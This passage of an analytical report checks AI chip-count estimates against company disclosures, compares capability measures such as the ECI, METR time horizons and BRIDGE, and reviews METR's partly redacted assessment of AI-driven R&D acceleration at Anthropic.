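The revenue figures don't match either. Huang said the 4 million Hoppers had brought in $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch AI's breakdown of Nvidia's revenue puts Hopper revenue at about $126 billion. That would be 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000, which is much closer to Huang's count.

Epoch AI considered several explanations besides rounding. Some of the $126 billion came from server equipment, though Huang's total should arguably include that too. Some may have come from the L40, which the model leaves out, but L40 sales would have had to reach an implausible figure of roughly $20 billion. The model may also underestimate revenue from software or other chip generations.

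This last explanation could account for both gaps. Moving about $18 billion of revenue from Hopper to Blackwell would add the 460,000 missing Blackwell chips to the estimate and reduce Hopper revenue to about $108 billion. Four million Hoppers would then have cost an average of $27,000 each, which is within the model's price range for most years. But Nvidia's comments on the split between generations were fairly specific, so an $18 billion error in the split is unlikely. The model's Blackwell prices may be too high instead. Dividing its Blackwell revenue of roughly $100 billion by 3 million chips gives about $33,000 each, the bottom of the range for the GB200. That average could be right if Nvidia sold many of the cheaper versions. Epoch AI left the difference unresolved.

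The match between Epoch AI's Hopper estimate and Nvidia's figure is weaker evidence than it looks. In January 2026 Epoch AI found that its code had used higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended, which made the chip count too low. Fixing the bug pushed the Hopper total above Nvidia's figure, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions slightly and got almost the same total as before. The Blackwell comparison is a better test because the estimate still differs from Nvidia's disclosure.

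### Amazon's Trainium2 chips

In early January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. On 5 February, Amazon announced "1.4 million chips landed", so the estimate was about 1.8 times the announced figure.

The word "landed" doesn't explain the difference between 1.4 million and 2.5 million chips. If it meant chips already running, Amazon could have received more than 1.4 million, but for the total to be 2.5 million, another 1.1 million would have to be waiting to be switched on. Epoch AI allows 10% for the wording and the date, which is far too little to cover the difference.

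The error must therefore lie in the count of chips at Amazon's two large sites or in the shares used to scale up that count. The later version of the model, with about 1.03 million chips at the two sites, shows how much each link matters:

| Change to the later model's middle values | Total Trainium2 chips |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 million |
| Anthropic uses 90% of all Trainium2 chips, not 75% | 1.5 million |
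| The same, and the two sites hold 85% of Anthropic's chips, not 77.5% | 1.35 million |
| Only the Indiana site uses Trainium2 | 1.2 million |
| Both sites have the fewest chips in their ranges | 1.2 million |

Anthropic's share could account for most of the later model's excess. The Mississippi site could also contribute, because Amazon has confirmed the use of Trainium2 only in Indiana. Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's electricity use also suggests that Anthropic had about 58% of Amazon's 1.4 million chips. The two sites together would hold 1.03 million chips, or 74% of the total, and Indiana alone would hold 51%. The power estimate is uncertain, but if it is right, Anthropic can't have been using all the chips at the two sites.

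Amazon's figure falls inside the later model's 90% interval of 1.3 million to 2.7 million, near the low end. If the distribution is lognormal, the model implied about a 10% chance of a total of 1.4 million or less. Epoch AI appears to have published this version after Amazon's announcement, so the interval doesn't count as a successful prediction.

Older evidence supported the right answer. In February 2025 Morgan Stanley forecast that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2 chips that year. SemiAnalysis' production chart showed about four times as many in 2025 as in 2024, which would mean about 275,000 in 2024 and almost 1.4 million over the two years. But it is easy to pick the right sources in hindsight, and Omdia's high estimate for 2024 could have supported a much larger total.

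The mistake had less effect on the world total. The extra 1.1 million chips equal about 730,000 H100e, or roughly 4% of the 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates for all chipmakers.

### Other disclosures

CoreWeave's stock-market filing provides a check on Epoch AI's power formula. The company added 197,000 GPUs, nearly all H100s or H200s, and 290 megawatts in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. The formula gives 1,454 watts, about 1% less. The close agreement is partly luck, because the 290 megawatts could be off by 3% if CoreWeave rounded its year-end totals to the nearest 10 megawatts.

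Epoch AI used Nvidia's accounts to check its estimate of what an H20 chip costs to make. After the US government restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025, Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of unsold H20s at cost. Epoch AI divided this by its estimated cost per chip and got 600,000 to 700,000 chips, the same range that other reports had given.

Cambricon's 2025 annual report seems to confirm analysts' estimate that the company made 25,000 to 26,000 AI chips in 2024. Cambricon made 127,673 chips in 2025, an increase of 409.84%, so it must have made about 25,042 the year before. However, that figure covers all the company's chips, and Epoch AI treats all 25,042 as AI chips. Cambricon sold about 13,900 more chips in 2024 than it made, and Epoch AI assumes that these were small chips for other devices. If the company also made some small chips that year, it made fewer AI chips than the analysts estimated.

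OpenAI's power disclosures make it possible to test estimates based on spending. Epoch AI converted press reports of OpenAI's cloud spending into chips and compared the results with those from the power figures:

| End of year | From disclosed power | From reported spending | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 384,000 H100e | 506,000 H100e | 32% higher |
| 2025 | 1.74 million H100e | 1.64 million H100e | 6% lower |

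The spending method converts a year's spending into a rate for the last day of the year, which is difficult when spending is growing fast. Epoch AI uses this method to estimate that Anthropic had 209,000 H100e at the end of 2024, but Anthropic has not published a power figure to check the estimate against.

Anthropic's accounts support a press report about its spending. The Information reported that the company spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Subtracting Sacra's figure for the first nine months leaves $2.4 billion for the last quarter. That fits the trend, since the expense EconoTimes reported for the first half of 2026 averages about $4.5 billion a quarter. The categories may differ slightly, because the later figures also include infrastructure.

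A company's plans are much weaker evidence than its results. In January 2024 Meta said it would buy 340,000 Hopper chips that year. Epoch AI says Meta never confirmed whether it did, and Omdia estimated that it bought 224,000. Intel expected to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 chips in 2025, but it later wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory, so Epoch AI doubts that it sold that many.

### Comparing chips with the supply of parts

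An estimator can also test a chip count by asking whether manufacturers had enough parts to make that many chips. An AI chip contains logic dies, which manufacturers cut from silicon wafers, and high-bandwidth memory. TSMC joins them using an advanced packaging process called CoWoS, which it also carries out on wafers. The packaging needed for a given number of chips is:

Packaging wafers = chips ÷ (chips per wafer × share that survive packaging)

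If 16 chips fit on a wafer and 95% survive, a million chips need about 65,800 wafers. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this kind of comparison as a check on its chip sales estimates. For the chips of Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, Epoch AI found:

| Part | Share of 2025 supply | Highest quarterly share |
|---|---|---|
| Packaging | about 87% | 99%, early 2025 |
| Memory, by value | about 90% | 97%, late 2025 |
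| Advanced logic wafers | about 10% | not given |

These shares vary somewhat between publications. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) gives a logic share of about 11%. Another Epoch AI page gives about 12% for logic and over 90% for both packaging and memory.

A share above 100% would mean that the chip count was too high or the supply estimate too low. All the shares are below 100%, so the chip counts are at least physically possible. But the annual test would have missed both errors described above, because correcting them would still leave the shares below 100%. Amazon accounts for about 7% of packaging. Multiplying its chips by 1.8 would raise that to about 12% and the total for the four companies to about 92%. The 460,000 missing Blackwell chips would need about $1.3 billion of memory, assuming 192 gigabytes per chip and $15 per gigabyte. That is about 4%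 of the market and would raise the memory share to 94%.

Quarterly figures leave less room for error, but they depend on guesses about timing. Epoch AI assumes that manufacturers package chips about eight weeks before selling them, so it assigns two-thirds of the packaging for each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. It estimated that the four companies used 99% of the available packaging in early 2025, and in many of its simulation runs they used more than was available.

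In the last quarter of 2024, 36% of the world's high-bandwidth memory, worth about $2.65 billion, went to buyers other than the four companies or was unaccounted for. Chinese companies were reportedly stockpiling memory before new US export controls. SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to China in December alone, and Epoch AI values those stacks at $1.3 billion to $1.7 billion. That 36% share fell to 15% in the next quarter, after the controls took effect. Random error in the chip counts would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

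Outside analysts have made similar estimates of how many parts each company used:

| Quantity | Epoch AI | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, packaging wafers in 2024 | 187,000 | 192,000 (JP Morgan) |
| AMD, packaging wafers in 2025 | 55,000 | 52,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Google, packaging wafers in 2025 | 81,000 | 80,000 (Global Semi Research); 96,000 (JP Morgan) |
| Nvidia, share of memory in 2025 | 69% | 68% (TrendForce) |
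| Amazon, share of memory in 2025 | 6% | 8% (TrendForce) |

JP Morgan's higher figure for Google may include chips that Broadcom made for other customers. The agreement between the estimates is encouraging, but they may not be fully independent. Epoch AI warns that any error in its chip sales model carries over to the parts, and elsewhere in its chip data it says it relies significantly on analysts' published results.

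### Comparing owners with sellers

Every chip sold has an owner, so the total owned should equal the total sold. The two totals differed until April 2026, when Epoch AI corrected its double count of Oracle's chips, amounting to about 1 million H100 equivalents.

Matching totals don't prove that the division between owners is right. Assigning 100,000 of Microsoft's chips to Meta by mistake would leave the total unchanged. An error in the sales estimate would also carry over into the ownership estimate through the "Other" category.

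For most of 2025, Nvidia said that large cloud providers accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue. Earlier analyst estimates put the combined share of Microsoft, Amazon and Google at only 37%. If both figures were right, Oracle would have accounted for the remaining 13%, more than Meta's estimated share, even though Oracle's capital spending was only about half of Meta's. Epoch AI therefore estimated Oracle's share at 7% to 8% and raised its estimates for Amazon and Google.

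Dividing a reported total cost by the number of chips can reveal similar problems in press reports. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 GB200 chips for a data centre in Texas. That is $100,000 per chip, at least twice the usual price even when networking is included. Epoch AI suggests that the $40 billion may include other equipment or a later expansion.

### Google's chip prices

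Google and Broadcom don't publish what Google pays for its TPU chips, so Epoch AI can only compare its prices with those of other outsiders:

| TPU version | Epoch AI's median | One research firm | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | $3,000 | none given |
| v5p | $6,000 | $6,000 | none given |
| v6e | $4,100 | $4,000 | none given |
| v7 | $12,000 | $8,000 | $12,000 and $13,000 |

The firm's price estimate of $8,000 for the v7 is below Epoch AI's range for that chip. If the v7 costs $4,600 to $5,500 to make, as Epoch AI estimates, a price of $8,000 would give Broadcom a profit margin of 31% to 43%. Broadcom's chief executive has firmly rejected a suggestion that margins on its custom AI chips were as low as 45% to 50%. The firm could still be right if the chip costs less to make than Epoch AI estimates. At a 60% margin, a price of $8,000 would imply a cost of $3,200.

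The disagreement has little effect on the 2025 totals, because Google was only starting to buy the v7. It matters more for 2026, since the same spending buys 50% more chips at $8,000 each than at $12,000.

### Held-out tests

For most models, developers haven't disclosed a figure to test an estimate against, so researchers rely on leaving out some of the data and checking how much the estimate changes. Epoch AI does this when it infers training compute from benchmark scores. If the estimate is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP with all the scores but 10²⁵ FLOP without one benchmark, it depends too heavily on that benchmark.

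An estimate can pass this test and still be wrong, because unusually good training data may raise a model's scores on every benchmark, including the withheld ones. A harder test would be to hide the known compute of a whole model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, and try to recover it from the model's scores. Even a method that passed this harder test could do badly on models from developers who don't disclose their compute, which are the models researchers most want estimates for.

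METR used a held-out test to compare different curves for calculating time horizons. It withheld whole families of tasks, because a model's result on one task can give away its result on a similar one:

1. Take one AI model and one family of tasks, and remove that model's attempts at those tasks.
2. Fit the curve to the remaining attempts.
3. Use it to predict how often the model succeeds at each withheld task.
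4. Measure the error, then repeat this for every family.

METR measured the errors using both the squared difference between predicted and actual success rates and a likelihood score, which penalizes confident mistakes much more. If a model fails a task, the likelihood score gives a penalty of 6.9 for a prediction of 99.9% success and 2.3 for a prediction of 90%. The squared errors for the same predictions are closer, at 1.00 and 0.81.

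The curve with the same slope for every AI model did best on both measures. Giving each model its own slope fits the known results more closely, but some of that improvement comes from fitting chance variation. When METR moved the slopes closer to their average, the predictions improved, and they were best when all the models had the same slope.

The test can't detect errors that affect the withheld tasks and the other tasks in the same way. Doubling every task length, for example, would leave the predictions just as accurate. Both sets of data also contain random errors in the task lengths. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the test can't show which curve is right beyond that point. It also can't show whether the tasks represent other kinds of work, or whether human working time is a good measure of difficulty for AI.

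### How much the track record proves

Amazon's Trainium2 is the clearest test of Epoch AI's chip counts, because Epoch AI published its estimate before Amazon gave its own figure. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang announced his company's totals before Epoch AI published its chip sales data, so the close match between their Hopper figures is not a successful prediction.

A handful of disclosures is also too few to show whether 90% intervals are wide enough. In five independent tests, intervals that contain the true value only 70% of the time still have a 17% chance of containing it in all five, compared with 59% for intervals that contain it 90% of the time. With 20 tests, the chances of a perfect record fall to 0.08% and 12%, so a perfect record would be much stronger evidence that the intervals are wide enough.

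Companies also choose what to disclose. Huang was promoting Nvidia's newest chips, Amazon was telling investors that customers had reserved all its Trainium2 capacity, and CoreWeave was preparing to sell shares. Companies with disappointing sales have less reason to publish a count. The estimates that outsiders can test may therefore be unrepresentative, and most concern chips and power. An accurate estimate of Nvidia's sales is only weak evidence that Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4's training compute is accurate.

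Updating a database can hide past errors. Epoch AI now uses Amazon's own figure, so its current estimate matches the disclosure exactly. The original estimate of 2.5 million is still available only because Epoch AI recorded it in its changelog and methodology. To measure an estimator's accuracy, researchers need the old estimates and their intervals, with the date of each estimate and of the disclosure used to check it.

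## Checking capability measures against one another

Researchers can check a capability measure only against other measures, because no company can announce a model's true capability the way Nvidia or Amazon could announce chip totals to test outsiders' counts. If two measures capture the same thing, they should rank models in the same order and show progress speeding up or slowing down at the same times. Agreement on the order tells us little when models are years apart, since almost any benchmark ranks GPT-5 above GPT-4. It is more informative to compare how the measures rank similar models and when they show the pace changing.

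### The ECI and time horizons

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) introduced the method behind the ECI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and tested whether it could predict METR's time horizons. They first used results from 38 benchmarks to calculate capability scores for 179 models. They then fitted a straight line between the capability score and the logarithm of the time horizon, using about 60% of the models that also had a METR horizon, and checked its predictions for the other 40%.

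The result was an R² of 0.85, meaning that the capability score accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons. Single benchmarks mostly did worse:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| Combined capability score | 0.85 |
| FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems | 0.97, from only about 10 models |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.75 |
| Median of 18 single benchmarks | 0.62 |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems | below zero |

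An R² below zero means the predictions were worse than guessing the average for every model. This is surprising for SWE-bench Verified, because METR's tasks are also mainly about software.

An R² of 0.85 is weaker evidence than it seems, because any two quantities that rise over time will be correlated. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which disputes METR's conclusion that growth is exponential, reports that METR's trend line had an R² of 0.98 using only release dates. That figure measures how well the line fits the models used to draw it, so it isn't directly comparable with a test on withheld models. Still, a stricter test would check whether models that score unusually high on the ECI for their release date also have unusually long horizons.

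Ho and colleagues' line converts a capability score C into a horizon in minutes:

Horizon = e^(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The first version of GPT-4 scores 1.60, which gives 3.8 minutes, close to METR's 3.5. GPT-5 scores 2.65, which gives about three hours, a third more than METR's 2 hours 17 minutes.

The formula also explains Epoch AI's original rule of thumb that the horizon doubles about every 5 ECI points. In the formula, the horizon doubles with every 0.19 units of capability on Ho and colleagues' scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which anchor the ECI, are 20 points apart on the index and 0.84 or 0.68 units apart on that scale, depending on the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A doubling therefore corresponds to about 4.5 or 5.5 ECI points.

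GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, allows a rough test of the rule. It scores 16 to 19 ECI points above GPT-5, depending on the version of the index. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, GPT-6 Astra's should be 21 to 32 hours. Faisal's second-hand report that it can finish tasks that take people about a working week suggests a horizon nearer 40 hours. The two figures agree reasonably well, given that the estimate extrapolates over more than three doublings and METR's intervals for strong models are wide.

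### Whether both measures sped up

Ho and colleagues also looked for a change of pace by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores of leading models. The fit was best when the lines met in April 2024. METR had separately noticed a possible acceleration that year.

| | Before | After | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability units per year | 0.352 | 0.689 | 1.95-fold |
| The same, converted to a horizon doubling time | 6.4 months | 3.3 months | 1.95-fold |
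| METR's doubling time | 7 months | 4 months | 1.75-fold |

The last column is the best evidence of agreement. The conversion in the second row comes from METR's horizons, so the doubling times would tend to be similar, but the conversion doesn't affect the ratio between the two periods.

However, the method falsely reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when Ho and colleagues ran it on simulated data with a constant rate of progress. For someone who already thought an acceleration was as likely as not, a positive result would raise the probability to only about 72%, even if the method never missed a real one. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study. The 1.95-fold change was also just below the twofold threshold they had set.

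### BRIDGE

Timing people on tasks, as METR does, is slow and expensive, so Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tried to infer human times from AI models' successes and failures:

1. Record whether each model succeeded at each task. Their data covered 51% of the possible pairs.
2. Estimate each task's difficulty and each model's ability together, using the same kind of S-shaped curve as the ECI but with individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks.
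3. Take METR's 170 original tasks, which have human times, and fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of the time.
4. Use that line to convert the difficulty of any other task into a human time, and each model's ability into a 50% time horizon.

The line fitted METR's tasks well, with an R² of 0.81, and people took 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. The other tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, machine-learning competitions, professional work in 44 occupations and Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. The inferred times could be checked against recorded human times for Cybench. Among the challenges that at least one model had solved, 92% of the inferred times were within a factor of two of the recorded ones. But the R² was only 0.45, and leaving out the unsolved challenges removed the hardest cases.

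Liu and colleagues found that horizons doubled about every six months and that the best model of late 2025 had a horizon of about two hours. That model was apparently Claude Opus 4.5, which they ranked first.

| | BRIDGE | METR, original suite | METR, larger suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | about 183 days | 196 days since 2019, 165 since 2023 | 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 |
| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2 hours | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

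Liu and colleagues' trend runs from early 2022 to late 2025, which doesn't quite match any of METR's periods. Their doubling time is inside METR's 95% interval for the original suite since 2023 (129 to 211 days) but outside the interval for the larger suite (107 to 161 days). BRIDGE therefore supports METR's long-run rate but not the faster recent one. Its two-hour horizon is less than half of METR's figure, near the bottom of METR's interval for the original suite and below the interval for the larger one.

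Liu and colleagues' result is only partly independent of METR's, although they call it independent validation. All their human times depend on METR's. If METR had overestimated the length of its long tasks, the line in step 3 would be too steep, and both groups would overestimate how fast horizons are growing. But the newest model with METR results in Liu and colleagues' data is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025. They rated later models using other benchmarks, so that part of the trend is new evidence.

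Liu and colleagues ranked Claude Opus 4.5 above Google's Gemini 3 Pro, while Epoch AI ranked it below. Liu and colleagues suspect that the choice of benchmarks caused the disagreement. The only results they used for Claude Opus 4.5 were from SWE-bench Verified, which may explain its higher rank. Ho and colleagues had found that a recent Claude model did better on that benchmark than its general score predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test that uses images. The top ten models in Ho and colleagues' ranking were within about 0.2 units of one another, or roughly four months of progress, so a small change in the benchmarks can easily reorder them.

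### Could the acceleration be a common artefact?

A sceptic can argue that these measures agree because they have so much in common:

| Measures | Tasks in common | Other overlap |
|---|---|---|
| ECI and METR | none in Ho and colleagues' list of benchmarks | many of the same models |
| ECI and BRIDGE | SWE-bench Verified and Cybench | many of the same models |
| METR and BRIDGE | METR's 170 tasks | human times and many of the same models |

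The measures also use similar statistical methods. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's method is a form of item response theory, with human time as an additional input. Even where the tasks differ, most have answers that a program can check. If developers began to concentrate on such tasks in 2024, all three measures could speed up together without a matching improvement in other kinds of work.

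An apparent acceleration can also come from a change in who is leading. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's from Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing 3- to 4-fold a year and Anthropic about 10-fold, so the total sped up because Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, if one developer improves steadily but faster than the rest, the record on a capability index will rise faster once that developer takes the lead, even though no developer has sped up.

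The trend barely changes when researchers remove some of the overlap. Ho and colleagues repeatedly dropped a random part of their benchmarks and recalculated the rate of progress. The median was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 for the full set. The middle 95% of results ranged from 0.43 to 0.64, so no single benchmark was responsible for the trend.

They also tested for benchmark gaming. They split recent benchmarks into those that a leading developer had used to advertise a model and those that no leading developer had, then calculated every model's capability from each group. The capability scores from the advertised benchmarks were only 0.12 units higher, which they equate to about two months of progress. A random split of the benchmarks would produce a gap that large about 22% of the time, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

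These tests are stronger evidence against the claim that developers trained for particular benchmarks than against the claim that they trained for a particular kind of task, because benchmarks that developers don't advertise may still resemble the ones they do. The gaming test also compared levels of capability rather than rates of progress, and it included no models from 2026.

### How fast algorithms improve

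A real acceleration needs a cause, such as faster growth in computing power or better algorithms. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much the training compute needed for a given capability falls each year. Ho and colleagues used this formula:

C = k × ln(F) + b

C is the capability score, F is the training compute in FLOP, and k is the gain in capability each time compute is multiplied by e. The remainder, b, represents the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb ÷ k).

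The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation differ in size but share the same algorithms and data, so differences in their capability should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about 6-fold each year.

Other methods gave very different answers:

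| Method | Capability gain per year at fixed compute | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range for the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama generations | 0.30 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
| k from all models with compute estimates | 0.21 | 2.7-fold | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Regression on compute and release date | 0.37 | 20-fold | 7 to 40 |
| Direct comparison of similar models | about 0.4 | about 10-fold | 2 to 400 |

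The methods' estimates of the gain in capability differ by a factor of about two, but their estimates of the saving in compute differ by a factor of seven, because k is in the exponent of the formula for the saving. With a gain of 0.3 a year, a k of 0.20 gives a 4.5-fold saving, while a k of 0.12 gives a 12-fold saving. The Llama generations alone produced values of k across that range, and Ho and colleagues couldn't explain why Llama 3.1's was so low.

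Each method also has its own bias. Newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, so estimating k from all models attributes some of the gains from algorithms to compute. The regression uses release dates to separate the two, but it can't do this reliably because compute also increases over time. Direct comparisons don't need k, but they depend on a few pairs of models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Treating this as a month of algorithmic progress would imply a 244-million-fold improvement in a year.

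The definition also affects the estimate. For the Llama generations, the estimate rises from 6-fold to 9-fold if one tracks the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models. A researcher who quotes a single rate of algorithmic progress should therefore say which models and which value of k it comes from.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Outsiders can't tell from public scores whether a developer has sped up because of algorithms, computing power or something else. In 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data that bears on this question, and METR published the results that November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

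According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's staff also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and staff numbers, and Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its research. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or unreleased models.

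METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the factor were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, according to the summary *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

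| Calculation | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9-fold (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1- to 2.9-fold |
| All developers' models | 1.4-fold |

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Following one company also avoids the problem that the leading developer can change. But METR offers two explanations for why the figure for all developers is lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

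METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it. In the main estimate, that would be about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR considered the 80% figure substantially uncertain and thought other factors probably influenced the initial acceleration in late 2025.

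Time horizons don't clearly confirm the acceleration. Ho and colleagues' rate for the period after April 2024 corresponds to horizons doubling every 3.3 months. If progress across all developers combined has since sped up 1.4-fold, horizons should now double about every 2.3 months. Faisal reported a doubling time of 3.6 months in November 2026. That figure may be an average over several years, and the relation between the two scales may have changed, so it doesn't clearly contradict the acceleration either.

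### The August risk report and the redactions

Anthropic had published its own assessment in August 2026, in a report on the risks from its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the report's public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

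The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at a factor of 2. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. An estimate of 1.97 can't show whether the company had met it, because the interval for a similar estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold.

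Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Readers can't repeat most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove any non-public information, removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster. Mowshowitz reports that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders have to take METR's word that it found no clear obstacle to further acceleration.

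METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even the full data might not settle the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.
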